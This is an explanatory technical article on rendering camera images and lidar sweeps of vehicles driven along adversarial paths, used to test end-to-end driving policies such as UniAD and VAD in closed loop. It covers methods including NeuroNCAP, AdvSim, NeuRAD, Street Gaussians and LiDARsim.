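# Neural rendering of adversarial trajectories for testing camera- and lidar-based driving policies

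## What is a rendered adversarial trajectory?

An adversarial trajectory is a path and speed profile that a tester picks for another vehicle in order to make a self-driving system fail. Rendering it means computing the camera images or lidar sweeps that the system's sensors would have recorded if the vehicle had driven that way. (Lidar measures distances with laser pulses; a sweep is one full turn of the sensor.) The rendering is based on a recording of a real drive, so the streets and vehicles are real and the tester invents only the movement.

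*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) starts from about 20 seconds of ordinary city driving in which a car moves along the next lane. It places that car, now stationary, in the lane of the ego vehicle, which is the vehicle being tested. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed and course, it hits the car after about four seconds. The original footage shows an open lane, so a renderer fitted to the recording generates the view with the stationary car ahead. Using these images, the driving software (the driving policy) has to brake hard or steer around the car. The stationary car is the attacking vehicle, and its trajectory has a speed of zero.

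### Policies that start from sensor data

Engineers can build a driving policy as a chain of modules, in which perception finds the other road users, prediction forecasts where they will go, and planning chooses a path for the ego vehicle. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023) says that most industrial systems run a separate model for each task, which makes it easier to divide the work between teams but loses information each time one model passes its output to the next and lets errors accumulate. *VAD* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2023) adds that a planner of this kind has no access to the raw sensor data. If the detector misses a cyclist, the later modules cannot recover that information.

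The alternative is an end-to-end policy, a single network trained to turn sensor data into a plan. Two such networks, both from 2023, appear in most studies of rendered attacks. UniAD, by Hu and colleagues, converts camera images into a bird's-eye-view map of features, then tracks vehicles, maps the road, forecasts motion and predicts which ground will be occupied, all to inform a final planner. The stages pass each other learned feature vectors instead of finished boxes, which reduces the effect of early mistakes. When UniAD is driving, but not during training, a final optimisation step moves the planned path away from ground that the network predicts will be occupied.

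VAD, from Jiang and colleagues, represents lane dividers, road edges and other vehicles' future motion as vectors rather than dense grids, and runs about two and a half times as fast as UniAD. It uses two seconds of past images to plan three seconds ahead. Its safety rules are part of the training loss, which penalises plans that pass too close to another vehicle, stray towards the road edge or point the wrong way along a lane. Both networks take images from cameras around the vehicle, signals about its own motion, and a command (left, right or straight), and both return a series of waypoints. They are old by the standards of the field, but UniAD was still a baseline in late 2026, when *Lao Siji* (2026) compared a newer policy with it on three closed-loop simulators built from real scenes.

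Testing a modular policy takes much less computation if the test skips the sensors and gives the planner a list of exact positions and speeds. Most earlier searches for dangerous scenarios did this. Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021) object in *AdvSim* that many situations are dangerous because a road user is occluded, hard to detect, or hard to forecast. In one of their lidar scenarios, the system under test plans a path into two occluded pedestrians at a crossroads. A planner with a perfect list would have known about both pedestrians from the start, so the test would not have revealed the failure. The same applies to a car that the detector finds but the forecaster wrongly expects to stay in its lane. An end-to-end network can't be tested this way because it doesn't take a list of positions as input.

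### Attacks through motion and attacks through appearance

"Adversarial" has an older meaning in machine learning that is easy to confuse with this one. Researchers have fooled vision systems by changing how things look to a sensor. They have added faint noise to pixels, stuck printed patches on objects, painted vehicles with odd textures, designed shapes that lidar detectors miss, and fired lasers at a lidar to create false points. An adversarial trajectory instead changes where a vehicle drives, within its physical limits, and leaves its appearance alone.

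A patch that blinds a detector exposes a weakness in the detector, but it matters on a road only if someone prints it. A motion attack, such as a cut-in that the policy fails to handle, can reproduce a situation that bad driving alone could cause. Wang and colleagues favor motion attacks for roughly this reason, arguing that they show which driving situations are hard.

In a rendered test, however, the distinction can be lost. If the renderer smears the attacking vehicle or gives it a ragged edge, the policy must handle an unintended change in appearance as well as the strange trajectory.

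### Open loop

Testers can score a policy without letting it drive. They usually use nuScenes (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 1,000 20-second scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore by cars carrying six cameras, one lidar and five radars. Human annotators marked the surrounding objects with 3D boxes at two moments in each second of recording. In the open-loop test, the policy receives the recorded images and returns a plan, and the score is the distance between that plan and the path the human driver took. The networks UniAD and VAD have average errors of 1.03 m and 0.72 m. Testers also check whether the plans collide with the recorded positions of other road users, which happens in 0.31% of cases for UniAD and 0.22% for VAD.

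Those numbers, though they look excellent, are weak evidence of how well a policy drives. When two routes are equally good, a policy scores worse for choosing the one the human didn't take. A policy can also improve its score through shortcuts. When Jiang and colleagues fed the ego vehicle's current status into VAD's planning stage, the average error dropped from 0.72 m to 0.37 m. They left that input out of their main comparison because a network can do well by extrapolating the vehicle's own motion, relying less on its view of the road. Finally, nuScenes contains normal driving without collisions, so a policy that can't avoid a collision loses hardly any points.

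Attacks can also be tested in open loop. To score their lidar scenarios, Wang and colleagues have the system make one five-second plan from a second of altered data, then check whether the plan runs into anything. Because the policy plans only once, it can't correct a mistake, but it also doesn't have to plan again from the situation that mistake would create.

### The closed loop

In closed-loop testing, the driving policy's plan moves the ego vehicle, which changes the next image. Ljungbergh and colleagues divide this process into four steps.

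1. **Render.** Given the position and heading of the ego vehicle and the calibration of its cameras, the renderer draws the current images, with the attacking vehicle at its current place on its trajectory.
2. **Plan.** The policy turns the images into waypoints.
3. **Control.** A controller converts the waypoints into a steering angle and an acceleration.
4. **Move.** A vehicle model works out where those commands take the ego vehicle a moment later.

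The renderer then draws the view from the new position, and the cycle repeats until there is a crash or the scenario ends. Researchers can choose how much of each plan the vehicle carries out before the next rendering. *RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) executes the first half second of a four-second plan before rendering again.

The controller in step 3 is usually a linear quadratic regulator (LQR). It approximates the vehicle's motion near the planned path with linear equations and picks the commands that minimise a weighted sum of squared distance from the path and squared control effort. Putting more weight on distance makes the vehicle return to the path faster and follow it more closely, but makes the ride less smooth.

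Step 4 uses the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. Its state consists of the position (x, y), the heading θ and the speed v. The commands are the steering angle δ and the acceleration a, and L is the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. The state changes as follows:

dx/dt = v cos θ,  dy/dt = v sin θ,  dθ/dt = (v tan δ) / L,  dv/dt = a

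The third equation makes the model behave like a vehicle rather than a dot that can slide sideways. If a small car with a wheelbase of 2.6 m travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) with its front wheels turned 5 degrees, its heading changes by 10 × 0.087 / 2.6, or about 0.34 radians (19 degrees) per second, where 0.087 is approximately tan 5°. At zero speed the heading doesn't change, however far the wheels turn. The model leaves out friction, suspension and steering delays, so it overstates the performance of a policy that relies on a violent last-moment swerve.

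Policies that do well in open loop often do worse in closed loop. *OPTED* (2026) gives the standard explanation that small errors carry the ego vehicle into positions the human demonstrations hardly covered, where the policy makes larger errors. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports a large gap between open-loop and closed-loop results even for newer planners that generate paths by diffusion or flow matching, now the predominant approach. It proposes changing only the handover from policy to controller, leaving the policy's training as it is. This helps, which suggests that part of the gap comes from how a vehicle executes a plan. That matters to a tester who runs every policy through the same controller.

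### The attack as a search

Wang and colleagues wrote the attack down in a form that fits nearly all later work, whatever the sensor. With the notation slightly adapted, the altered sensor data are

x_adv = f(x, τ_adv, τ_ego)

Here x is the original sensor recording. The attacking vehicle's trajectory, τ_adv, is a list of its positions, headings and speeds over time, and τ_ego is the same for the ego vehicle. The sensor resimulation function f takes the recording and both trajectories and returns x_adv, the data the sensors would have produced if the vehicles had followed those trajectories. It needs τ_ego because the cameras and lidar are mounted on the ego vehicle.

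Write π for the policy, so that π(x_adv) is the plan it makes from the altered data. The attack is then

τ_worst = argmax ℒ(π(x_adv), x_adv), over all τ_adv in T

The loss ℒ grows as the plan gets worse, for instance when it leads into another vehicle, and "argmax" means the trajectory that makes ℒ largest. T is the set of trajectories the tester allows. Without this limit the search would be trivial, because a car that could jump to any position could always cause a crash. Wang and colleagues restrict T to paths that a bicycle model can produce and that hit neither the other road users nor the ego vehicle on its original, human-driven path. The last condition guarantees that at least one safe path exists, so any collision could have been avoided.

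The search treats the policy as a black box. It proposes a trajectory, calls f, runs the policy, records the loss and repeats. Ljungbergh and colleagues design collision courses by hand instead of using an optimiser, then add random shifts in position, rotation and speed, and run each scenario 100 times. The same formula describes their test, except that human judgement replaces most of the argmax.

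In open-loop testing, τ_ego is fixed in advance, normally as the recorded path, so the tester can compute x_adv all at once. In closed-loop testing, τ_ego depends on the policy's earlier plans, which depended on earlier rendered images. This means f must run again at every step, and any flaw in its output affects where the next image is taken from.

### Scores for what the policy detects

When a policy crashes, the obvious check is whether it had detected the attacking vehicle. UniAD and VAD both output the objects they detect, and most studies score such output with two metrics that Caesar and colleagues defined.

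Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a detector finds objects. A predicted box counts as a match if its centre lies within a set distance, measured on the ground, of the centre of a real object of the same class. With a lower confidence threshold, the detector finds more of the real objects (higher recall) but usually raises more false alarms (lower precision). Average precision is the normalised area under the precision-recall curve, and the dataset's rules exclude the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10%. mAP is the mean of the average precision over four matching distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m) and ten object classes.

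The nuScenes detection score, or NDS, also takes in how accurate the matched boxes are:

NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, e))]

The sum covers five average errors e, for position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. Each error is capped at 1 so that one very large value can't dominate the sum. *OmniScene* (2025) lists UniAD with an mAP of 0.380 and errors of 0.684, 0.277, 0.383, 0.381 and 0.192. Subtracting each error from 1 and adding the results gives 3.083, five times the mAP gives 1.900, and a tenth of their total is 0.498.

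If a policy's NDS drops when it receives rendered images of an unaltered scene instead of real ones, the renderer has made its detections worse. A stable NDS is weaker evidence that the renderer is adequate, because an average nuScenes frame contains 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians, and the score could stay almost the same even if the policy failed to detect the one car that matters.

### Two possible causes of a crash

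Suppose the search returns a trajectory and the policy drives into the attacking vehicle. The loss is high because the policy made a bad plan from the output of the renderer f. The policy might have crashed on a real road too, or f might have drawn a car that no camera would ever have recorded, and the policy would have coped with a real one. The argmax does not distinguish between these cases, so an optimiser will return a trajectory that causes a rendering error as readily as one that exposes a flaw in the policy. Adversarial trajectories are also hard to render accurately, because they bring vehicles close and turn them to show sides that the recording never captured.

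Zhao and colleagues measured how much this can matter. They took nine scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, another collection of recorded drives, and gave one vehicle in each a new motion: cutting in, approaching head-on, or standing still and facing the ego vehicle. Two variants of each motion gave 54 closed-loop runs. They tested the camera-based planner GTRS-Dense on two sets of these runs, with the same prescribed motions in both. In one set, the attacking vehicle was a Gaussian-splatting model fitted only to the views in the recording; in the other, it was a complete car that a generative network had built from a single recorded image. The planner avoided a collision in 12 of the 54 runs with the fitted model and in 34 with the complete car.

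The first set of results alone would put the planner's failure rate at 78%, but at least 22 of those 42 collisions disappeared when the car was rendered differently. The 37% rate in the second set may not be the true rate either, because the network invented the sides of the car that no camera had recorded, and no photograph exists to check them against. The invented car might be easier to recognise than the real one, in which case the second test understated the failure rate.

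## How are camera images rendered for a vehicle on a new path?

To draw a car in a place where it never drove, a renderer needs a three-dimensional model of the car, separate from the model of the street. Software builds both models from the log, which is all the data the recording vehicle's sensors stored during the drive. Five cameras taking ten pictures a second produce 1,000 photographs in 20 seconds. Many show the same wall or bumper from slightly different positions, and the software uses those differences to work out how far away each surface is.

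### From a log to separate models

*NeuRAD* (Tonderski, Lindström et al., 2024) requires camera images with known camera poses, lidar point clouds, and estimates of the size and pose of every moving road user.

A camera's pose is its position and orientation. Poses come largely from satellite positioning and motion sensors, which drift. If a pose is off by a few centimetres, two photographs place the same pole in different spots, and the reconstruction shows a duplicate beside it. Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, refines the poses before reconstruction, according to NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, which Li Auto engineers co-wrote. NVIDIA's reconstruction software, NuRec, can also adjust them while it fits the scene.

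Each moving vehicle gets a 3D box in every frame. Human annotators draw the boxes, or a detector and a tracker estimate them. The box keeps the same size in every frame, and its sequence of poses is the vehicle's recorded trajectory.

The boxes divide the scene into separate models. Everything outside them goes into a static background model in world coordinates, while each vehicle gets its own model, in coordinates fixed to its box with the origin at the centre. Julian Ost and colleagues introduced this division in 2021 in a system named Neural Scene Graphs, and *Instant NuRec* (2026), a paper from NVIDIA, describes it as now standard. Its advantage is that a moving car is stationary in its own coordinates, so a photograph of its rear and one of its side taken seven seconds later can be combined as two views of a static object.

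Both models need a starting guess. *Street Gaussians* (Yan, Lin et al., 2024) collects the lidar points that fell inside a vehicle's boxes over the whole log, shifts them into the vehicle's coordinates, and colours each one from the pixel it lands on. If a vehicle has fewer than 2,000 points, the method places 8,000 random ones in its box instead. The software then renders a view that a camera recorded, compares it with the photograph, and adjusts the models slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this 30,000 times, and also penalises depths that disagree with the lidar.

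A car gets its own model only if the software counts it as movable. NuRec decides this from the object's class and motion, as NVIDIA's *How NuRec Works* explains. A car that stays parked throughout the log may therefore become part of the background, and a tester then can't move it.

### Moving a vehicle by moving its box

To place a vehicle in the world at time t, the renderer applies the box's pose to every point in the vehicle's model:

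p_world = R_t × p_vehicle + T_t

R_t is the rotation matrix for the vehicle's orientation, and T_t is the position of the box's centre. Editing a trajectory means replacing R_t and T_t at each time step before rendering, without refitting anything. Leaving out a vehicle's model removes that vehicle from the scene, and placing another model adds a vehicle.

Suppose that at some moment the ego vehicle is at the origin, with x pointing ahead and y to the left. In the recording, another car drives parallel to it in the next lane, with its centre at (20, 3.5) metres. The car's right rear lamp is at (−2, −0.8) in the car's own coordinates, so its world position is (18, 2.7). To make the car cut in, the tester moves its centre to (15, 1.75) and turns it 10 degrees to the right. Rotating (−2, −0.8) by that angle gives about (−2.11, −0.44), and adding the new centre puts the lamp at (12.89, 1.31).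 Every other point on the car moves by the same rule.

The viewing angle also changes. A camera at the origin views the recorded car from about 10 degrees off straight behind and the edited car from about 17 degrees, on the same side. If the car was ever closer during the log, some recorded image probably shows it from that angle. A head-on attack is harder to render because it requires images of the car's front, and the cameras may have recorded only its rear.

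Most splatting systems store a colour that varies with viewing direction, so that paint can shine from one side and look dull from another. They represent this variation with spherical harmonics, a standard set of functions on the sphere. When a car turns, these functions have to rotate with it. *DecoupleGS* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2026) rotates them along with the car's geometry. Without that step, a highlight would keep facing the compass direction it had in the recording.

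A rigid vehicle model can't show the front wheels turning as a hostile car swerves, so the rendered images lack a cue that a real cut-in would give the policy.

### How a pixel gets its colour

A radiance field is a function, usually a neural network, that returns an opacity and a colour for a point in space and a viewing direction. To compute a pixel, the renderer sends a ray from the camera through that pixel, picks points along the ray, and asks the function about each. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *UniSim*, derive the opacity α from the signed distance s to the nearest surface, which is positive outside an object and negative inside it:

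α = 1 / (1 + exp(β s))

Far outside the object α is close to 0, on the surface it is 0.5, and deep inside it approaches 1. The parameter β sets how abrupt the change is. The renderer then combines the points from near to far:

C = Σ c_i α_i Π_{j<i} (1 − α_j)

Here c_i is the colour of point i, and the product runs over all points j nearer to the camera. Each factor (1 − α_j) is the share of light that point j lets through, so the product is the share of light from point i that reaches the camera.

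If a ray meets three points with opacities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, the first has a weight of 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for everything behind it. The second has a weight of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which leaves 0.2. The third has a weight of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The remaining 0.02 is the weight of the background, usually the sky.

Suppose the first two points belong to a dark car with brightness 0.1 (0 is black and 1 is white), and the third to a white van behind it with brightness 0.9. Ignoring the sky, the pixel's brightness is 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.162 = 0.242, more than twice the car's. If the car's two points had opacities of only 0.3, their weights would be 0.3 and 0.21, and the van's would rise to 0.441. The van would then make up almost half of the pixel, so the car would look half-transparent.

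Fitting can still leave a car half-transparent. A grey car that only passes in front of grey asphalt produces nearly the same pixels whether it is solid or half-transparent, so comparing the rendered image with the photographs doesn't correct its opacity. The fault becomes visible when a tester moves the car in front of something else. *HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) guards against this in the vehicles it inserts by also comparing each car's rendered opacity with its outline in the photograph, which pushes the inside of the outline towards fully solid.

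Gaussian splatting uses the same blending formula but finds the points differently. It stores the scene as a list of ellipsoids, each with a centre μ, three lengths, a rotation, an opacity and a colour. The lengths form the diagonal of a matrix S, and with the rotation R they give the covariance matrix that describes the ellipsoid's shape, Σ = R S Sᵀ Rᵀ. When a vehicle turns, its ellipsoids have to turn as well, so the renderer multiplies their rotations by R_t. It then projects each ellipsoid onto the image as a soft-edged ellipse:

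μ′ = K W μ,  Σ′ = J W Σ Wᵀ Jᵀ

W converts world coordinates to camera coordinates, K contains the lens calibration, and J is a linear approximation of the projection. The opacity α_i at a pixel displaced by d from the ellipse's centre is the stored opacity multiplied by exp(−½ dᵀ Σ′⁻¹ d), so opacity decreases towards the edge. The renderer sorts the ellipsoids by depth and blends them.

Splatting is faster because it processes only the ellipsoids in the scene, while a radiance field has to be evaluated at many points along every ray, including points in empty air. Splatting also divides the image into small tiles, usually 16 pixels on a side, and for each tile processes only the ellipses that touch it.

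### Radiance fields for whole streets

UniSim (Yang et al., 2023) builds a closed-loop simulator from a single driving log. Each log was 8 seconds long and came from one front camera and a lidar. UniSim stores learned features in three-dimensional grids at several resolutions, and a small network converts the features at any point into shape and appearance. To save memory, it stores background features only near surfaces that the lidar hit. When a tester moves a car, the car's features replace the empty space at its new location. The renderer greatly reduces the number of rays it needs by computing a small image of features, which a convolutional network then enlarges into the final picture.

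UniSim also corrects the vehicles' trajectories during fitting, because the tracker's bounding boxes jitter from frame to frame. If a box is 20 cm too far left in one frame, that frame's image of the car doesn't line up with the others in the car's own coordinates, and the side of the car looks smeared in the render. Shifting the box during fitting realigns the images.

Tonderski and colleagues pointed out that UniSim looks for surfaces near lidar points, so it misses tall structures close to the car that are outside the lidar's limited range of heights. This becomes obvious with wide lenses or cameras mounted at other angles. They also found that enlarging the feature image made fine detail inconsistent. Their method, NeuRAD, still enlarges the image, but it gives less weight to grid features that are finer than the patch of scene a ray covers, and it chooses sample points without relying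 on the lidar. One network represents the street and all the vehicles, with each vehicle's index number used as a fourth coordinate in the feature grid. NeuRAD handles cameras facing in all directions and was run on five driving datasets without retuning.

NeuRAD models the camera's rolling shutter, which is especially relevant to attacks. Most vehicle cameras read an image row by row, so the scene changes during the readout. If the readout takes 30 milliseconds and an oncoming car closes at 30 m/s, the car is 0.9 m closer in the last row than in the first. NeuRAD assigns each ray its own time and interpolates the poses of the camera and the vehicles to that time.

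NeuRAD's developers released its source code, while UniSim's stayed private. NeuRAD became the renderer in the NeuroNCAP collision tests, as Tonderski shows in *Neural Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. Much of the early evidence on rendered attacks therefore comes from radiance fields.

### Gaussians and real-time rendering

In *Street Gaussians*, Yan and colleagues applied the same decomposition to splatting. On a single graphics card, fitting takes about half an hour and the result renders at 135 frames per second at 1,066 × 1,600 pixels. They measured rendering more than 100 times as fast as the earlier methods they compared. At 135 frames per second, a policy with six cameras could get about 22 complete sets of images a second, enough to run a closed loop in real time if the policy itself is fast enough.

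Like UniSim, Street Gaussians corrects the tracked boxes while fitting, giving each frame's box its own small shift and change of heading. The software deletes any of a vehicle's ellipsoids that fall outside its box, to keep them from spreading into places the cameras couldn't see. The sky is too far away for ellipsoids, so the renderer looks it up by direction in a cubemap, a set of six square images on the faces of a surrounding cube.

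Zhou and colleagues found that correcting every frame independently worked poorly, because nothing stops a corrected car from hopping sideways between frames. HUGSIM ties the frames together with a unicycle model, in which a vehicle moves from one frame to the next at a constant forward speed v and turning rate ω. With x and z as the ground coordinates and θ as the heading, the steps are:

x_{t+1} = x_t + (v_t / ω_t)(sin θ_{t+1} − sin θ_t)
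z_{t+1} = z_t − (v_t / ω_t)(cos θ_{t+1} − cos θ_t)
θ_{t+1} = θ_t + ω_t

The fit penalizes trajectories that depart from these equations or change speed or heading abruptly. A closed-loop simulator can also use the smooth curve to find a vehicle's pose between two recorded frames. HUGSIM models the ground separately, using flat ellipsoids at nearly the same height as their neighbors, to keep lane markings straight when the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path.

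Early splatting methods lacked some of NeuRAD's sensor modelling. *SplatAD* (2024), from Zenseact and Chalmers University of Technology, which also worked on NeuRAD, restored it. SplatAD estimates how fast each ellipsoid moves across the image and shifts it to match each image row's capture time, because projecting every ellipsoid again for each row would take too long. It renders about ten times as fast as the radiance-field methods and produces lidar data from the same ellipsoids.

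NuRec applies this design on an industrial scale. It sorts the ellipsoids into layers for the background, the road, rigid vehicles and pedestrians, and uses a cubemap for the sky. It outputs a single file containing the ellipsoids, the box tracks, the recorded path of the ego vehicle and a drivable map. An attack edits only the box tracks. NuRec also renders fisheye images directly, whereas ordinary splatting would first have to straighten the images and discard pixels near the edges.

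### Sides that no camera recorded

Gaussian splatting makes a car faster to render but adds no information about its far side. Yang and colleagues used two assumptions to infer what is missing. The first is that vehicles are symmetric about their lengthwise centre line, so if the log shows only the right side, its mirror image can be used for the left. This works well for body shape but less well for details, since mirroring reverses lettering and can copy a lit indicator onto the wrong side.

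The second assumption is that cars resemble one another. UniSim represents each vehicle as a short list of numbers, which one shared network expands into the vehicle's feature grid. Because the network trains on many vehicles recorded from different sides, it can infer the hidden parts of one car from the visible parts of others. The inferred back or side is plausible but may not match the real car.

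HUGSIM replaces the recorded car with one photographed from all sides, which avoids guessing how the unrecorded sides look. Zhou and colleagues reconstructed more than 100 vehicles from 3DRealCar, a collection of photographs of real cars, and a tester can insert any of them as the attacking vehicle. In their tests, these vehicles looked better from random angles than those taken from the driving logs. However, the inserted car was never on the recorded street, and its paint still shows the lighting from where it was photographed.

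A third approach is NVIDIA's Asset Harvester, which generates a complete 3D vehicle from one or a few images in the log, much like the network in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. According to NVIDIA, the generated vehicles usually have no shadows and colours that don't match the scene, so they need further work.

### Exposure, light and shadow

Cameras on the same vehicle choose their own exposure and white balance, so one wall can look yellowish in the front camera and bluish in the side camera. A fit that ignores this has to explain the difference somehow, often with false colours that depend on the viewing direction. NeuRAD learns a short list of numbers for each camera that captures its habits. HUGSIM computes a correction from the camera's pose and applies it to the blended colour:

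C′ = A C + b

A is a 3 × 3 matrix that mixes and scales red, green and blue, and b is an offset. NuRec has a similar correction for each camera, based on how camera electronics process an image.

A vehicle's apparent colour also changes as it drives through light and shade. Street Gaussians models each vehicle's colour coefficients as a sum of cosines over time, which takes far less storage than a separate set for every frame. This reproduces the recording well, but the colour can be wrong after an edit because it depends on time, not location. If the recorded car passed under a bridge five seconds into the recording, the edited car will darken at five seconds wherever it is. NuRec models brake lights and indicators in a similar way, so an attacking car that brakes hard at a new moment may do so with its brake lights off unless the tester controls them separately.

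DecoupleGS, published by Li and colleagues at Tongji University in August 2026, tries to match a vehicle's colours to the light at its new location. It uses vehicles from 3DRealCar and estimates the local light by averaging the colours of the background ellipsoids near the vehicle, giving more weight to close and visible ones. It then adjusts the vehicle's colours with a linear formula that the team had calibrated on synthetic examples. When they switched this step off, their measure of angular lighting error rose from 6.8 to 48.5 degrees.

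Shadows need separate treatment, because a vehicle's box doesn't contain the shadow that falls on the road beside it. An inserted car without one seems to float. HUGSIM assumes that the sun is directly overhead and puts flat, dark ellipsoids under the car that fade towards the edges. DecoupleGS darkens the road beneath the vehicle instead:

c_final = c_ground × (1 − λ I M)

M is a soft mask the size of the vehicle's footprint, I is the strength of the dominant light, and λ is a constant. The shadow is therefore dark in sunshine and faint under cloud. Neither method produces the long sideways shadow of a low sun, and Li and colleagues list cast shadows and mirror-like reflections among their method's weaknesses. NVIDIA's Harmonizer, a generative model that edits the rendered frames, can also add shadows. NVIDIA warns, however, that it usually lowers measured image quality until engineers adapt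 it to the cameras in use.

### Many vehicles, in the right place

A detailed car takes many ellipsoids, so splatting can lose its speed advantage in a crowded scene. DecoupleGS deletes ellipsoids that contribute little to the visible image, then replaces the shapes and colours of the rest with the nearest entries in small shared tables (512 shapes and 1,024 colours). In scenes with six or more inserted vehicles, Li and colleagues measured 38.5 frames per second with DecoupleGS, against 12.1 with ordinary splatting. Memory use fell from 3.8 to 1.1 GB, and image quality dropped only slightly.

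DecoupleGS also corrects the vehicles' positions, because a reconstruction's coordinates can drift relative to the road map, which would put a car partly in the wrong lane or sink its wheels into the asphalt. It matches each trajectory to a lane centre line and shifts and rotates the trajectory as a whole. It then estimates the road height under the car's corners by averaging the heights of the background ellipsoids there, weighted by opacity. Without the map alignment, the average position error rose from 0.05 to 0.48 m.

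The correction is valuable because a difference of half a metre can determine whether a cut-in ends in a collision. However, Li and colleagues designed it for background traffic, which mostly follows lanes, whereas an attacking vehicle may cross them on purpose. It needs some care in an adversarial test, because shifting the attacker's whole trajectory towards a centre line would preserve the shape of the manoeuvre but change the gap to the ego vehicle. The method also works less well on overpasses and where the software detects lanes poorly.

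### Reconstruction in one pass

All of these systems fit each scene separately. *Instant NuRec* puts NuRec's fitting time at roughly 75 minutes a scene. NVIDIA reports 4,000 reconstructions a day, which at that rate would take 5,000 hours of computing, or more than 200 machines running around the clock.

A feed-forward model replaces the repeated fitting with a single network, already trained on many drives, that takes in the photographs and outputs the ellipsoids directly. NVIDIA trained one such model, Instant NuRec, on about 40,000 driving clips, which took around six days on eight multi-processor machines. The trained model reconstructs a 10- to 20-second scene in about 1.5 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast as NuRec.

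The network reads two to four images per second from each camera, along with the camera poses. It predicts each pixel's depth, which places the pixel at a point in space, and classifies the pixel as road, sky, movable object or part of the ego vehicle. It then generates ellipsoids from these points. Other parts of the network predict the sky cubemap and a colour correction for each camera. For long clips, the software processes overlapping stretches and merges the results, keeping each distant background ellipsoid only if no other stretch includes a much closer view of that spot.

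Each movable point follows a short trajectory of straight lines through three positions, one each for the previous, current and next images from the same camera. Its ellipsoid fades out beyond the first and last positions. The network can therefore replay a scene without vehicle boxes, which are among the most error-prone inputs.

The ellipsoids have trajectories, but their stored attributes don't identify which vehicle they belong to, so a tester who wants to move one car for an attack still needs boxes to group them. Each movable ellipsoid also lasts for only a second or less, so a view of the car's side from early in the log doesn't automatically carry over to a later moment when the cameras see only its rear. It would carry over in a model that combines every photograph of the vehicle in one set of coordinates.

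NVIDIA ran five driving-policy configurations in closed loop on 140 scenes with both kinds of reconstruction, and the policies ranked in the same order with each. This supports using the fast version to choose between policies, but it doesn't show that the fast version renders a rerouted vehicle equally well. The fast version's image quality is modestly lower, and it needs further training for camera arrangements very different from those in its training data.

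NVIDIA's own workflow still includes fitting. *Reconstruct an AV Scene with NuRec* recommends starting this slower process from the fast model's output, so that it needs far fewer iterations. In the documented command, that output initialises only the background layer, so it provides no head start on the vehicles a tester might later turn into attackers.

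## How are lidar sweeps altered, and what did attacks on lidar-based systems find?

Showing a car on a new path takes different editing in lidar data than in camera images, where the renderer repaints pixels. A lidar beam usually measures only the first surface it hits, so inserting a car means deleting the points it would block. Removing a car leaves a gap because the sweep has no measurements of the surfaces it hid.

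### What a sweep contains

A lidar fires a laser pulse and times the echo. With c as the speed of light and Δt as the time between firing and return, the distance is:

d = c Δt / 2

A spinning lidar has a column of lasers on a rotating base. *LiDARsim* (Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues, 2020) simulates a common model with 64 lasers, which turns about ten times a second and collects around 110,000 returns per sweep, or full turn. Each return has a distance and an intensity (the strength of the echo). Software can arrange a sweep as a range image, a grid with one row per laser and one column per horizontal direction (azimuth), where each cell holds a distance. *LiDARsim* uses 2,048 columns, so each covers about 0.18 degrees.

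A car 1.8 m wide fills about 39 columns at 15 m and about 15 columns at 40 m. Its height in the image shrinks by the same factor, so the number of points on it falls roughly with the square of the distance.

The car also casts a shadow, an area behind it with no points. At 15 m from the lidar, it hides a strip 4.8 m wide on a wall 40 m away. A tester who moves the car has to fill the old shadow with points that the lidar never recorded and delete the points in the new shadow, including those of any pedestrian standing there.

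Some beams hit a surface but return nothing, which is called ray drop. For a target of fixed cross-section, the returning power falls with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the distance leaves a sixteenth of it. Dark materials and shallow angles weaken the echo further. Manivasagam and colleagues found that real sweeps have about 10% fewer points than geometry alone predicts, with far fewer on some vehicles.

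### A library of streets and vehicles

The best-known lidar attack used LiDARsim, a simulator built at Uber and the University of Toronto. LiDARsim reconstructs streets and vehicles from sweeps recorded by Uber's fleet, which drove through each scene about three times. It removes the moving objects, aligns the sweeps to within centimetres, and keeps one point per 4 cm cube. It then turns each point into a surfel, a small disc whose tilt it estimates from the neighbouring points. Each surfel stores the intensity, distance and angle of the original measurement.

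The vehicles come from a bank of more than 25,000 objects. The software collects the lidar points inside each object's human-drawn box over 25 seconds, mirrors them across the vehicle's lengthwise centre line, aligns them, and converts them to surfels. The bank includes unusual vehicles that bought 3D models would probably lack, such as a car with its boot open and a truck carrying a tractor.

To simulate a sweep, LiDARsim follows each beam in a straight line to the nearest surfel. Because the lidar moves while it turns, each beam gets its own starting point, and the simulator updates the other vehicles' positions at 360 moments per turn. A neural network then uses the beam's distance and angle, the stored intensity and similar inputs to estimate the probability that the beam returns. The simulator uses that probability to decide at random whether the beam returns, because real ray drop is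 partly random.

Manivasagam and colleagues checked the network by training vehicle detectors on simulated sweeps and testing them on real ones. Average precision was 69.2 with no ray drop and 69.4 when the simulator dropped 10% of the points at random. The network raised it to 71.6, close to the 72.3 they got by copying the real pattern of missing beams. The gain therefore depends on which beams are dropped, not just how many. A detector trained on real sweeps reached 75.2, so ray drop doesn't explain the whole gap between simulated and real data.

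### Editing a recorded sweep

In AdvSim, Wang and colleagues edit a lidar sweep in four steps. They use LiDARsim to simulate only the parts of the sweep that an attack changes, and keep the real points everywhere else.

1. Delete the real points inside the moved vehicle's old box.
2. Cast beams at the background mesh and use the results to fill the old shadow.
3. Cast beams at a vehicle from the bank, placed at the new position.
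4. Merge the real and simulated range images, keeping the shorter distance in each cell.

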